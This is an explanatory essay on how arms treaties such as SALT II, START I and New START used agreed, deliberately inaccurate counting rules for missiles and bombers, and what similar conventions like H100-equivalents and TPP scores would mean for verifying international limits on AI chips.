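# Deliberately inaccurate counting rules in arms treaties, and what they would mean for limits on AI chips

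## What it means to count weapons or chips by agreed convention

A treaty that limits weapons needs a rule for counting them, and some of these rules use numbers that every party knows are wrong. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired on 5 February 2026, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, though these long-range aircraft can carry many nuclear bombs or cruise missiles. The New York Times' *Arms Control May Be Different on Paper and on the Ground* describes an official photograph of an American B-52 beside everything it can carry at once: 14 cruise missiles, four B61-7 bombs and two B83 bombs. Under the treaty, a bomber carrying those 20 weapons counted as one warhead toward a limit of 1,550.

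This result comes from a counting rule, which sets how much each item adds to a party's total under a limit. For bombers, New START used attribution, which means counting each aircraft as a fixed number of warheads, whatever it actually carried or could carry. For missiles, it used actual-load counting, which means counting what is really on each item and sending inspectors to check. Article III of the treaty, as published by NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit), counts the re-entry vehicles emplaced on deployed missiles. A re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects one warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. The load can differ from one missile to the next because many missiles are MIRVed, meaning that they hold several warheads, each able to strike a different target. START I, the 1991 treaty, had used attribution more widely, treating missiles as well as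 bombers as "associated with" a certain number of warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains.

Whether the bomber rule produced an undercount or an overcount depends on which figure is treated as the true one. One warhead per bomber is a severe undercount of what a B-52 can lift. But it is an overcount of what a bomber carries on an ordinary day, because bombers normally carry no warheads, as the Federation of American Scientists' *US Drops Below New START Warhead Limit For The First Time* points out. The accuracy of actual-load counting also depends on the figure chosen. It gives the right number for the warheads on a missile today but leaves out upload potential, the ability to put stored warheads back on missiles that carry fewer than they can hold. Kristensen (2010), a nuclear-weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, noted that American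 missiles had many such empty places and Russian missiles almost none.

If the true figure is carrying capacity, the bomber rule is also biased, because it always undercounts. Random errors tend to cancel out across a large fleet, but this undercount grows with each bomber added. The New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* put the American force at 44 nuclear-capable B-52s and 16 B-2s, which together counted as 60 warheads. The B-52s alone could carry 880 weapons, at 20 each.

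### Agreed fictions, errors, cheating and exemptions

An agreed fiction is an attributed number that all parties know to be inaccurate but accept as binding for the count. Kristensen called the bomber rule "fake", which is a fair description of its arithmetic, but neither government was deceived, because both knew what a B-52 could carry when they signed.

Measurement error differs from an agreed counting rule because nobody chose it, and better information can reduce it. In *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips the main designers have sold, using company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, or 1.5 times in either direction from the central estimate. Fuller disclosure by the companies would narrow them. By contrast, even if Washington had learned the exact load of every Russian bomber,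 each bomber would still have counted as one warhead under the agreed rule.

Cheating means hiding the true number from the other side. With chips, this would mean keeping an undeclared stock outside the count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who would visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. A smuggled chip would break the agreement even if the rest of the count were accurate, whereas an American crew that loaded 20 weapons on a B-52 did not violate the arms treaty.

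An exemption leaves an item out of the count altogether, and under a treaty cap a party could own any number of exempt items. A bomber counted as one warhead still uses up part of the limit, so a party at its limit must give up a warhead elsewhere to add another bomber. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, included an exemption in its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule's main entry for advanced chips does not apply to a chip that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres and that scores below 4,800 on the performance scale explained later in this section.

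Fictions and exemptions overlap more than this suggests. When a B-52 with 20 weapons counts as one, the rule has the same effect as an exemption for the other 19. Kristensen similarly wrote that the treaty "essentially removes strategic bombers from arms control".

### What can be checked from outside

States have accepted such rules largely because more accurate counts would require more access to each other's facilities. A state can check some facts without entering the other side's territory by using its national technical means (its own satellites and other remote sensors). Bombers can be counted this way because they are large and kept at known airfields. In defending New START, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research organisation, said that American satellites and sensors could track the number of Russian bombers but not the number of warheads at their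 bases. Checking what is in a bunker requires on-site inspection, in which officials of one party visit the other's facilities.

New START allowed each side 18 such visits a year, by Kristensen's account, and ten of them were for counting the warheads on deployed missiles. According to the US officials he cites, the United States wanted real numbers for bombers too, but Russia refused because it did not want inspectors in the weapons bunkers at its bomber bases. The negotiators therefore based the bomber count on the number of aircraft. By contrast, the bomber count in the 2002 Moscow Treaty, under the American definition, included both the weapons loaded on the aircraft and those stored at their bases.

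The difficulty of checking explains why the parties used a fixed number, but not why that number was one per bomber. Kristensen asked at the time why they had not chosen 10 or 12, which would have been closer to a medium load. Multiplying the visible bombers by 12 requires no more access than multiplying them by one, so the number attributed to each bomber is a separate matter for bargaining.

### Counting AI chips

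An AI chip is a processor built mainly to train or run AI models. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives as examples Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, a name kept from earlier chips made for graphics), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. It says these chips are the most important physical input to training and deploying AI systems, and that a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them.

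That concentration is a large part of why proposals for international limits on AI start from chips. The fullest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It would ban training runs above a set number of arithmetic operations and enforce the ban by locating existing chips, tracking new ones and monitoring their use. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. They would rather limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training, so the draft limits computation instead. Scher and Thiergart add that tracking chips is better than tracking buildings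 because many scattered data centres may be able to train a model together, and secret sites may be hard to find.

The draft requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 "H100-equivalents", but it does not cap any party's total stock of chips. Such a cap would need the same kind of unit, because chips differ too much in computing power to count one for one.

An H100-equivalent expresses any AI chip as a multiple of one Nvidia H100, by some stated measure. Scher and colleagues use arithmetic speed and set the unit at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or a total processing performance of 15,824. Total processing performance (TPP) is the score in US export controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

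TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of an operation called multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. The 2 is there because makers' data sheets conventionally count one multiply-accumulate as two operations.

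At 16 bits, the H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its score is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Peak speed usually doubles when the bit length is halved, so at 8 bits the same chip would perform 989 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, and its score would again be 2 × 989 × 8 = 15,824. If the scores at different bit lengths differ, the rule uses the highest.

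A chip's conversion rate, the number of counted units that a rule assigns to one chip of that model, is its TPP divided by 15,824. US regulators have already used TPP to limit quantities as well as to classify single chips. The February 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let an exporter send one buyer up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

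Both units are conventions even before a treaty adopts them. TPP is calculated from the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in its own literature, not the speed that users achieve. It ignores the speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data, and it leaves out memory and the links between chips. The H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, has a TPP of 15,832 according to *BIS Reverses Course*, an article from the data-centre contractor Introl, so it counts as almost exactly one H100. Yet it has 141 gigabytes of memory, while Scher and colleagues' figures imply 80 for the H100. They concede that memory matters in training, though less than speed does, and their definition of a cluster includes a separate memory threshold. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also considers memory. It eased the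 review of some chip exports to China, but only for chips below limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between memory and processor).

The H100-equivalent has no single settled definition. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), an earlier Epoch AI estimate, used 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's current sales database uses 8-bit speed, which puts Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100s, and the group calls the measure an imperfect proxy. No parties have bound themselves to either definition, so neither is an agreed fiction yet. A treaty would create one if it counted each TPUv7 as 2.3 H100s and all parties knew that the chip does better or worse than that in practice.

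An inspector could read a chip's model name and look up its conversion rate without learning what the chip is computing, much as an observer could count a bomber without opening a bunker. But chips would be harder to count, because they sit in racks indoors, while bombers stood on airfields in view of satellites. Satellite images may reveal a data centre but not give a reliable count of the chips inside. Even a crude count would probably require entry to the building, supply-chain records, or chips that report their own location.

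### Where people disagree

Few authors have written about deliberate inaccuracy in chip counts, so most lessons for chips have to be inferred from the arms record. The dispute over New START's bombers raised issues that would come up again with chips, including what it would take to get access for inspectors. A defender of attribution has to believe that the other side would refuse the inspections an accurate count needs, or would demand too much in return. A critic may think that a government serious about the limit would allow them, or that newer technology could check the count less intrusively.

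People also disagree about how much error a limit can tolerate, which depends on the limit's purpose. A few hundred uncounted warheads may matter little between two countries that each have well over a thousand. If a cap on chips is meant to keep every party below the computing power needed for one dangerous training run, a much smaller undercount could defeat it.

A counting rule can be equally wrong about every bomber and still favour the side with more weapons for its bombers. Kristensen estimated that, at 2010 force levels, the bomber rule would have left about 450 American warheads and 860 Russian ones uncounted. The choice of unit for chips could also favour one side, because counting by speed could rank the same two stockpiles differently from counting by memory.

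Durability may be the hardest of these matters for chips. Drift is the widening gap between what a counted item is credited with and what it can do as technology or practice changes. The United States has already had to retire one measure of computer performance for this reason. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that officials found the old formula could not keep up with computer design, because it rated systems built from cheap, widely sold processors as equal to specialised high-end machines. Designers also respond to the measure, as Nvidia did with the H20, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes as a downgraded chip made specifically to comply with export thresholds. The gap can also open quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of summaries updated in November 2026, the world's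 capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity measured by 8-bit speed, the basis of Epoch AI's H100-equivalent, grew 2.6-fold.

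## Deliberately inaccurate counts in SALT II, START I and New START

New START's rule of one warhead per bomber had precedents in two earlier treaties, which overcounted some weapons and undercounted others. SALT II, signed in 1979, could count missiles as MIRVed when they were not. START I undercounted the weapons that bombers could carry, and it also counted some warheads that were no longer on their missiles.

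### SALT II: counting launchers by type

SALT II limited heavy bombers and launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes that fire long-range missiles. It did not limit the total number of warheads. The official text of SALT II (1979) allowed each side 2,250 launchers and bombers from 1981. At most 1,320 of these could be launchers of MIRVed (multiple-warhead) missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. At most 1,200 could be launchers of MIRVed missiles, of which at most 820 could be on land.

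The US Senate refused to ratify SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty's ceilings still had some effect. The Soviet Union withdrew SS-17 missiles to stay within them, according to *Making A Virtue of Necessity* (Norris and Cochran, 1990), a working paper for the Natural Resources Defense Council.

Launchers were convenient to count because satellites could see them. A treaty that cut missiles but left their silos and launch tubes in place would have been easier to cheat on. The US Congressional Research Service (1982) warned that a state could secretly put extra missiles into the remaining launchers.

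The limits on MIRVed missiles were harder to check, because a satellite could photograph a silo but could not count the warheads on the missile inside. The negotiators therefore classified whole types of missiles and launchers. A missile type counted as MIRVed if its owner had flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, even if other tests of that type had used only one. If one launcher contained or fired a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed, except those for testing and training.

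The rule relied on flight tests because these were visible from a distance. *SALT II: Verification* (1979), by Milburn and Watman, two researchers at Ohio State University, described how the United States watched Soviet tests with satellites and with radars on land and at sea. These sensors could detect the separate warheads directly. Analysts could also infer their number from the movements of the "bus", the part of the missile that carries the warheads and releases them one at a time. Milburn and Watman thought that no military would trust a new missile without ten to thirty tests, so a MIRVed type was unlikely to escape notice.

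They prepared the paper as testimony for a simulated Senate hearing and argued firmly that the treaty was verifiable, but they did not expect verification to detect every violation. They allowed that the Soviet Union might be able to secretly deploy about 100 extra land-based missiles of an existing type. In their view, verification had to catch militarily significant cheating early enough for the United States to respond.

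The type rule could overcount MIRVed missiles, because a single-warhead missile in a silo of a MIRVed type counted as MIRVed. As long as the tests were visible, the rule could undercount them only if their owner hid them in silos of another type. Milburn and Watman thought such a substitution would be noticed, because the two kinds of silo looked different and needed different command facilities.

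The type rule put launchers in the right class or overcounted them, but it showed little about how many warheads they held. A Soviet SS-18, which had been tested with ten re-entry vehicles, and an American Minuteman III, which carried no more than three in service, each counted as one launcher under the limit. The treaty limited this difference by barring each side from putting more re-entry vehicles on a missile type than it had already tested on that type. That would have allowed seven on the Minuteman III, so the United States separately promised to stay at three.

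Each bomber with long-range cruise missiles also counted as one toward the limit. A further clause limited bombers to an average of 28 of these missiles each, and B-52s and other existing bombers could have no more than 20. In calculating the average, every bomber counted as carrying the most missiles that any bomber of its type was equipped to carry. SALT II therefore assumed a full load, which would have overcounted the missiles on a half-empty bomber. START I later took the opposite approach.

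### The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The hardest case for the launcher rule was two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. In the autumn of 1976 Fred Iklé, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, described the problem to Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, in a memorandum titled *SALT MIRV Verification*. Iklé wrote that the fields had 180 launchers between them, all of the type that American analysts associated with the SS-19, a MIRVed missile. But intelligence indicated that some held SS-11s, an older missile without MIRVs, and the United States had "no hard evidence on the mix".

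Soviet negotiators in Geneva had just offered to count all launchers of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 toward the MIRV limit except those in the two fields, which they wanted treated as a special case. They said that more of the silos there held missiles without MIRVs than with them. Iklé welcomed the offer as a major step, partly because it suggested that missiles with and without MIRVs were mixed only in these two fields.

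The United States could not check the Soviet statement from outside. A one-sentence "common understanding" attached to Article II of the final treaty settled the matter by including all the launchers in both areas in the MIRV totals. The SALT II text does not mention the SS-11 in this connection or estimate the mix.

If the number of silos was still 180 in 1979, the two fields accounted for 22% of the 820 MIRVed land-based missiles that the Soviet Union was allowed. If the Soviet description was true and still held, at least 91 of the missiles counted as MIRVed in those fields had no MIRVs. The rule spared both sides an argument about what was in each silo. It also meant that the Soviet Union gained nothing under the MIRV limits by leaving SS-11s there, since it could replace them with more powerful SS-19s without adding to its count. Each replacement would also have made the count more accurate.

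This case also weakens Milburn and Watman's assurance that silos for the two kinds of missile looked different, because here both kinds sat in the same type of silo. To prevent a repetition, the negotiators agreed that launchers either side built or substantially altered after the treaty took effect would need external features showing whether they were for MIRVed missiles.

### START I: a fixed number for each missile and bomber

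START I limited warheads as well as launchers and bombers, but its warhead limits applied to the "warheads attributed to" each weapon. Article II allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 attributed warheads, according to the US State Department's text of the treaty. At most 4,900 of those warheads could be attributed to ballistic missiles.

The parties calculated these totals without counting each other's deployed warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), each party counted the other's silos, submarine tubes and bombers, assumed that every working launcher held a missile, and multiplied by the number of warheads listed for that type in a database that the parties had agreed on and kept up to date. A missile carrying fewer warheads than the listed number still counted as carrying the full number.

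For most missiles, the listed number was the most re-entry vehicles the owner had tested on that type. The treaty applied the same principle to new types, with a minimum based on lifting capacity for some designs. Under its testing rules, if a missile went through the motions of releasing ten re-entry vehicles but released only four, the test counted as ten, because it had shown that the missile could aim and release that many.

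The Minuteman III was an exception. SALT II recorded that the United States had tested it with seven re-entry vehicles, but START I counted it as three. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* lists 1,500 warheads for the Minuteman III in September 1990, when the force had 500 missiles, according to Norris and Cochran. Using the highest tested number would have given a count of 3,500, far more than the missiles carried.

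Negotiators could also bargain over the number of warheads listed for a missile type. Norris and Cochran reported that the US Navy wanted to lower the figure for its Trident II missile from eight to six. A force of 21 submarines with 24 missiles each would then have counted as 3,024 warheads instead of 4,032. They called this an especially egregious kind of "discounting".

The bomber rules in Article III undercounted capacity by much more. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight, but only up to a set number of aircraft. Any other nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs or short-range missiles it could carry.

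The Congressional Research Service gives the maximum load as 20 cruise missiles for an American bomber and 16 for a Soviet one, so the rule counted each side's best-equipped aircraft at half their capacity. The discount was smaller for other aircraft. Norris and Cochran put the capacity of B-52s at 12 to 20 cruise missiles, depending on the aircraft, and one that could carry 12 counted as ten, an undercount of only two.

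Norris and Cochran worked out what this would mean for the American force. The United States had 1,600 operational air-launched cruise missiles and could keep them all on 95 bombers:

Counted warheads = 95 × 10 = 950

Cruise missiles kept = 1,600

Uncounted cruise missiles = 1,600 − 950 = 650

The same 95 bombers could have carried 1,900 cruise missiles at 20 each, leaving 950 uncounted. Norris and Cochran give a close figure, "1000 or so", elsewhere in the paper. All 1,900 would have counted under SALT II, which assumed a full load.

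The gap was proportionally larger for bombers without cruise missiles. Norris and Cochran give the example of an aircraft with 24 bombs and short-range missiles that counted as one warhead. According to the Arms Control Association, 92 American B-1 bombers counted as 92 warheads in January 1998. The Congressional Research Service says that bombers in this class could carry 16 or more weapons. At that rate, the 92 aircraft would have been able to carry at least 1,472.

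Norris and Cochran thought START I sounded more ambitious than it was. They projected that, under a nominal limit of 6,000 warheads each, the United States would keep about 9,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,000. The combined cut would be roughly 30%, although American officials and many journalists spoke of 50%. These forecasts were based on a draft of the treaty and depended on what each side would choose to deploy, although the discount in the counting rules did not. Norris and Cochran also doubted the official reason for the discount, which they called "alleged verification difficulties", and wanted the next treaty to count every type of weapon.

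### How the bomber discount began

The discount dates from the meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. The leaders failed to agree on missile defence or the elimination of nuclear weapons, but their officials settled several practical questions in working groups. According to Sokov's *Reykjavik Summit*, these included the overall limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles, and how to count bombers that carried gravity bombs. The rule for bombers with cruise missiles took six months of intense negotiation and was not settled until 1990.

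Edward Rowny, an American arms negotiator, traced the idea to a conference in Dagomys, in the Soviet Union, before the Reykjavik summit. He suggested to Soviet officials there that all the air-launched cruise missiles on a bomber might count as one warhead, and the bomber itself as one delivery system. In an oral history interview, he recalled that Marshal Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet armed forces, made the same proposals at Reykjavik and that they eventually went into START.

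Rowny's recollection does not quite fit the treaty. Under START I, a bomber with cruise missiles counted as ten or eight warheads, and only bombers without them counted as one. Rowny may have been right that the Soviets proposed an idea that was originally American, but the negotiators did not adopt it for the weapons he had in mind. Sokov's chronology fits the final text better because it separates the rule for bombs, settled in 1986, from the rule for cruise missiles.

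Both sides therefore accepted a discount in principle several years before they completed a treaty. They had different bomber forces to protect. Sokov notes that the United States had a large advantage in aircraft, while the Soviet Union relied more on land-based missiles.

### Warheads that had already left

START I could also produce large overcounts, because the attributed warheads stayed in the total until the owner destroyed or converted the launcher or bomber. Article III counted every deployed launcher as containing a missile, even after the owner had removed it. A new silo counted as loaded once its builders had poured the concrete or 12 months after they started to dig, whichever came first.

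When the Soviet Union broke up, weapons covered by START I were left in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as well as Russia. By January 1998 all the nuclear warheads in Ukraine had gone to Russia, but Ukraine still had missiles and bombers awaiting destruction. The Arms Control Association's table lists 932 warheads for them (580 for missiles and 352 for bombers), although the true number was zero.

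The bomber figure results from two inaccurate rules. Its 352 warheads correspond to 44 aircraft at eight warheads each. The treaty counted eight for each aircraft even though they were unarmed, and it would still have counted eight if each had been fully armed with 16 cruise missiles.

The United States had a similar overcount. The Air Force removed its last Peacekeeper missiles from 50 silos in 2005 but did not destroy the silos, so they continued to count under START I. The Arms Control Association's earlier figures list 500 warheads for the Peacekeeper (under the name MX), or ten per missile. On that basis, the empty silos would have added 500 warheads to the American total until the treaty expired in December 2009.

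Outside observers had better evidence that a silo had been destroyed than that its missile had been removed. To remove a silo from the count, its owner had to dig it out to a depth of at least eight metres or blow it up to a depth of at least six. Satellite images could show the result, but an empty silo with its lid closed looked much like a loaded one.

### New START: exact numbers for missiles, one for each bomber

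Before New START, the 2002 Moscow Treaty limited the United States and Russia to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each but did not define the term, so each country used its own counting rule. The United States included the weapons stored at its bomber bases, while Russia counted no bomber weapons. Neither count was an agreed fiction, because the two countries had not agreed on any number for a bomber.

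New START brought back common rules but dropped the fixed warhead number for each type of missile. Each side declared how many warheads its deployed missiles carried and updated the figures every six months. Inspectors could visit a base up to ten times a year. The hosts gave them a list of how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors then picked one missile at random and checked it against the list.

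The check worked by deterring cheating. If one missile in ten at every base had carried an undeclared warhead, a single inspection would have had a 10% chance of finding one, and ten inspections about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Exact counts rose and fell with the ordinary movement of weapons. Between September 2013 and the next count six months later, Russia's total rose from 1,400 warheads to 1,512, and the American total fell from 1,688 to 1,585. The Federation of American Scientists attributed the Russian increase to fluctuations in the number of launchers and warheads in service rather than to a buildup. Counting a fixed number of warheads per missile would have removed the fluctuations caused by changes in how many warheads each missile carried, but not those caused by launchers entering and leaving service.

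The missile count also kept one deliberate inaccuracy. The United States was considering conventional warheads for some ballistic missiles, and New START allowed them, but each one would have counted toward the nuclear limit, overstating the nuclear arsenal of any party that used them. The rule probably made inspections simpler, because inspectors only had to count re-entry vehicles, without establishing what was inside them.

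For bombers, the parties returned to attribution and set the number at one for every nuclear-armed type, including those with cruise missiles. The uncounted warheads in Kristensen's estimate are the difference between two totals for the forces of 2010:

| | Estimated strategic warheads | Count under New START | Left uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,100 | 1,650 | 450 |
| Russia | 2,600 | 1,740 | 860 |

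By this estimate, the rule left out about 21% of the American total and 33% of the Russian one. Kristensen pointed to the Russian base at Engels, where 36 bombers would count as 36 weapons although the base might hold hundreds of weapons. He also noted that the bomber rule left room under the limit that could be used for more missile warheads, since New START had no separate limit for each kind of weapon. If Russia had cut its counted warheads to exactly 1,550 and kept the 860 uncounted ones, it would have had 2,410, more than the Moscow Treaty's upper limit of 2,200.

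Under the Moscow Treaty, the United States had shipped many bombs and cruise missiles from bomber bases to central storage, which lowered its count. The new rule removed this incentive, because New START counted neither weapons stored in bunkers at the bases nor those in distant depots.

The opposing view is that New START overcounted bomber warheads. The treaty was supposed to count warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, as the Congressional Research Service points out, but an inspector who looked at a bomber would have found none. The parties needed some number if bombers were to count at all, so they counted each bomber as one warhead. On this view, the 60 American bombers added 60 warheads to the total that were not on any aircraft.

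Kristensen and the Congressional Research Service agree about where the weapons were, but differ over whether a bomb stored near a bomber belongs in a count of deployed warheads. The short time needed to load it supports Kristensen's view that it does. The Federation of American Scientists says that the United States took its bombers off alert in 1992 but still has hundreds of weapons at their bases, and could load them within days or weeks. It estimates that a total of up to 800 weapons are available for the bombers, and describes loading them as the quickest way for the country to increase its deployed force. A count could leave out the stored weapons if it were meant to show what could be used in a sudden attack, but would have to include them if it were meant to show how large a force could be within a month.

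### The end of New START

New START expired in February 2026, leaving American and Russian strategic weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped exchanging the data and notifications that the count largely relied on, and the United States responded in kind. The US State Department later judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this assessment came from national technical means, without on-site checks.

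In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year without verification. When the treaty expired, Axios reported that the two governments might continue to observe the limits, but neither president had approved an arrangement. One of the federation's researchers and Igor Morić of Princeton University had already proposed a form of arms control that would rely on satellites and other remote sensors to count missile launchers and bombers, as SALT II did. To convert those counts into warhead totals without inspections, the parties would again need either declarations they could not fully check or a fixed number of warheads for each weapon.

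The table below sets out the rules. "Capacity" means the most that an aircraft could carry.

| Treaty and item | Counting rule | Reality | Direction of error | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, missile launchers | MIRVed if the type had been tested with MIRVs | Some could hold missiles without MIRVs | Overcount of MIRVed launchers | Launchers and flight tests, from outside |
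| SALT II, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk | All launchers MIRVed | A mix of SS-11s and SS-19s among 180 launchers in 1976 | Overcount | The launchers, but not the mix of missiles |
| START I, missiles | Fixed number for each type, usually the highest tested | Some carried fewer, and some silos were empty | Mostly accurate or an overcount | Launchers, flight tests and the destruction of silos |
| START I, bombers with cruise missiles | 10 (US) or 8 (Soviet), up to a set number of aircraft | Capacity up to 20 (US) or 16 (Soviet) | Undercount of capacity | Number and type of aircraft |
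| START I, other nuclear bombers | 1 | Capacity of 16 or more | Undercount of capacity | Number and type of aircraft |
| START I, Ukraine in 1998 | 932 warheads | None left in Ukraine | Overcount | Whether missiles, silos and bombers still existed |
| New START, missiles | Actual load, with every warhead treated as nuclear | The declared load | Accurate, but an overcount if any were conventional | One missile at random in each inspection |
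| New START, bombers | 1 | Usually none on board; capacity up to 20 (US) or 16 (Russia) | Overcount of daily load, undercount of capacity | Number of aircraft, but not the weapons in storage |

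## The case for accepting an inaccurate count that can be checked

Defenders of New START's bomber rule in 2010 did not claim that it was accurate. Steven Pifer, a retired American diplomat at the Brookings Institution who supported the treaty, called the rule "somewhat arbitrary" in *New START* (Pifer, 2010). He argued that counting the weapons actually loaded would not work for bombers, because neither country kept nuclear weapons on board.

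Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, made a similar point in her opening statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2010). She said that the rule of counting each aircraft as one warhead "strikes a balance" between the fact that the aircraft are empty and the fact that they have a nuclear mission.

Both welcomed the new treaty's use of real counts instead of fixed numbers for missiles, and Pifer's figures show why. In July 2009 START I's rules credited the United States with more than 5,900 warheads when it deployed about 2,200, and Russia with almost 3,900 when most analysts put the true number at 2,600 to 2,700. Both therefore defended the bomber rule only where the parties could not count the real load, or could not agree to let each other do so.

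### Definite answers and fewer inspections

Most disputes about a count have a definite answer if the rule is based on visible objects. New START gave every heavy bomber a unique identifier, so each side could compare the aircraft it saw with the other side's list. Stored bombs would have been harder to verify, since they can move between bunkers, workshops and distant depots. According to Pifer, START I similarly limited silos and launch tubes because they were easier to monitor than the missiles themselves, which both sides also built for tests and as spares.

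The 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban show what can happen when the evidence is less clear. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive checks. Daley adds that opponents of a full ban could present any remaining uncertainty as a reason to reject it. A count of aircraft leaves opponents less uncertainty to cite, although the number of weapons available for those aircraft remains just as uncertain.

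The bomber rule also kept inspectors out of weapon stores, which was Russia's aim according to officials cited by Kristensen. *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2010) is less certain, and suggests that Russia may instead have wanted to keep leaving stored weapons out of the count, as it had under the Moscow Treaty. If so, the argument from secrecy is much weaker.

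New START's rule that conventional warheads on missiles counted as nuclear is a better example of a good trade. Pifer wrote that the alternative was a "far more intrusive" system of checks. The error would have been small, since an earlier American plan called for at most 28 conventional warheads, less than 2% of the 1,550 limit. The bomber rule also saved the parties an inspection, but by Kristensen's estimate it left hundreds of warheads uncounted on each side.

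### Why a state that complies may still refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) provides the general theory behind this argument. It argues that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but that the same access may expose secrets an enemy could use. A state may therefore refuse inspections even when it has nothing forbidden to hide.

They give Iraq as an example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the offices of the agency that protected Saddam Hussein. These were plausible places to hide weapons work, but inspectors could also learn there how to overthrow him, which the United States was trying to do.

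Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches. The first will keep to a deal only if cheating does not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is what the state can expect to gain by cheating. It pays a cost k to arm and has a chance λ of succeeding in any one period, and success brings an advantage G over what it would get if the deal collapsed. The left-hand side is what it can expect to lose. S is the surplus that the deal creates, and the cheater forfeits it if the arming succeeds and becomes obvious, or if monitoring detects the attempt first, which has a chance τ. The factor δ discounts future gains and losses. (G is shorthand here for a longer expression in the original.)

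In an invented example where δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, k is 0.1, S is 2 and G is 6, monitoring must have at least a 43% chance of catching an attempt. If G falls to 4, an 18% chance is enough. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating changes the balance of power less.

There is also a limit to how much monitoring a state can safely allow. Beyond that limit, the inspecting state learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the limit allows, no amount of inspection will produce an agreement.

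Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and journalists could watch being built, but not armies or air forces, which would have needed inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspections would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites anywhere, at any time, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections, including a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials accepted these narrower inspections although they knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations.

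The theory does not cover counting rules, so applying it to them is an inference. Counting each bomber as a fixed number of weapons reduces the openness that a count requires. Coe and Vaynman come closest to this idea in a footnote, where they suggest that the interwar powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, so that nobody had to tell a military truck from an ordinary one. They add that the loss to the civilian economy might have been too great.

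In their model, the bomber rule makes an extra bomber easy to detect but does not help detect an extra bomb. The rule is therefore worth accepting only if the uncounted bombs would give their owner little advantage, that is, if G is small for those bombs.

### Slower weapons, or no treaty at all

Defenders had a reason to think the uncounted weapons mattered less than others. Gottemoeller called bombers "slow-flyers" that were poorly suited to a first strike. Pifer added that crews can be recalled after take-off and that bombers would have to get past air defences, which no treaty limited. He wrote that American negotiators had sought favourable treatment for bombers on these grounds for some 40 years. A rule that undercounts bomber weapons may also encourage governments to rely on bombers instead of missiles.

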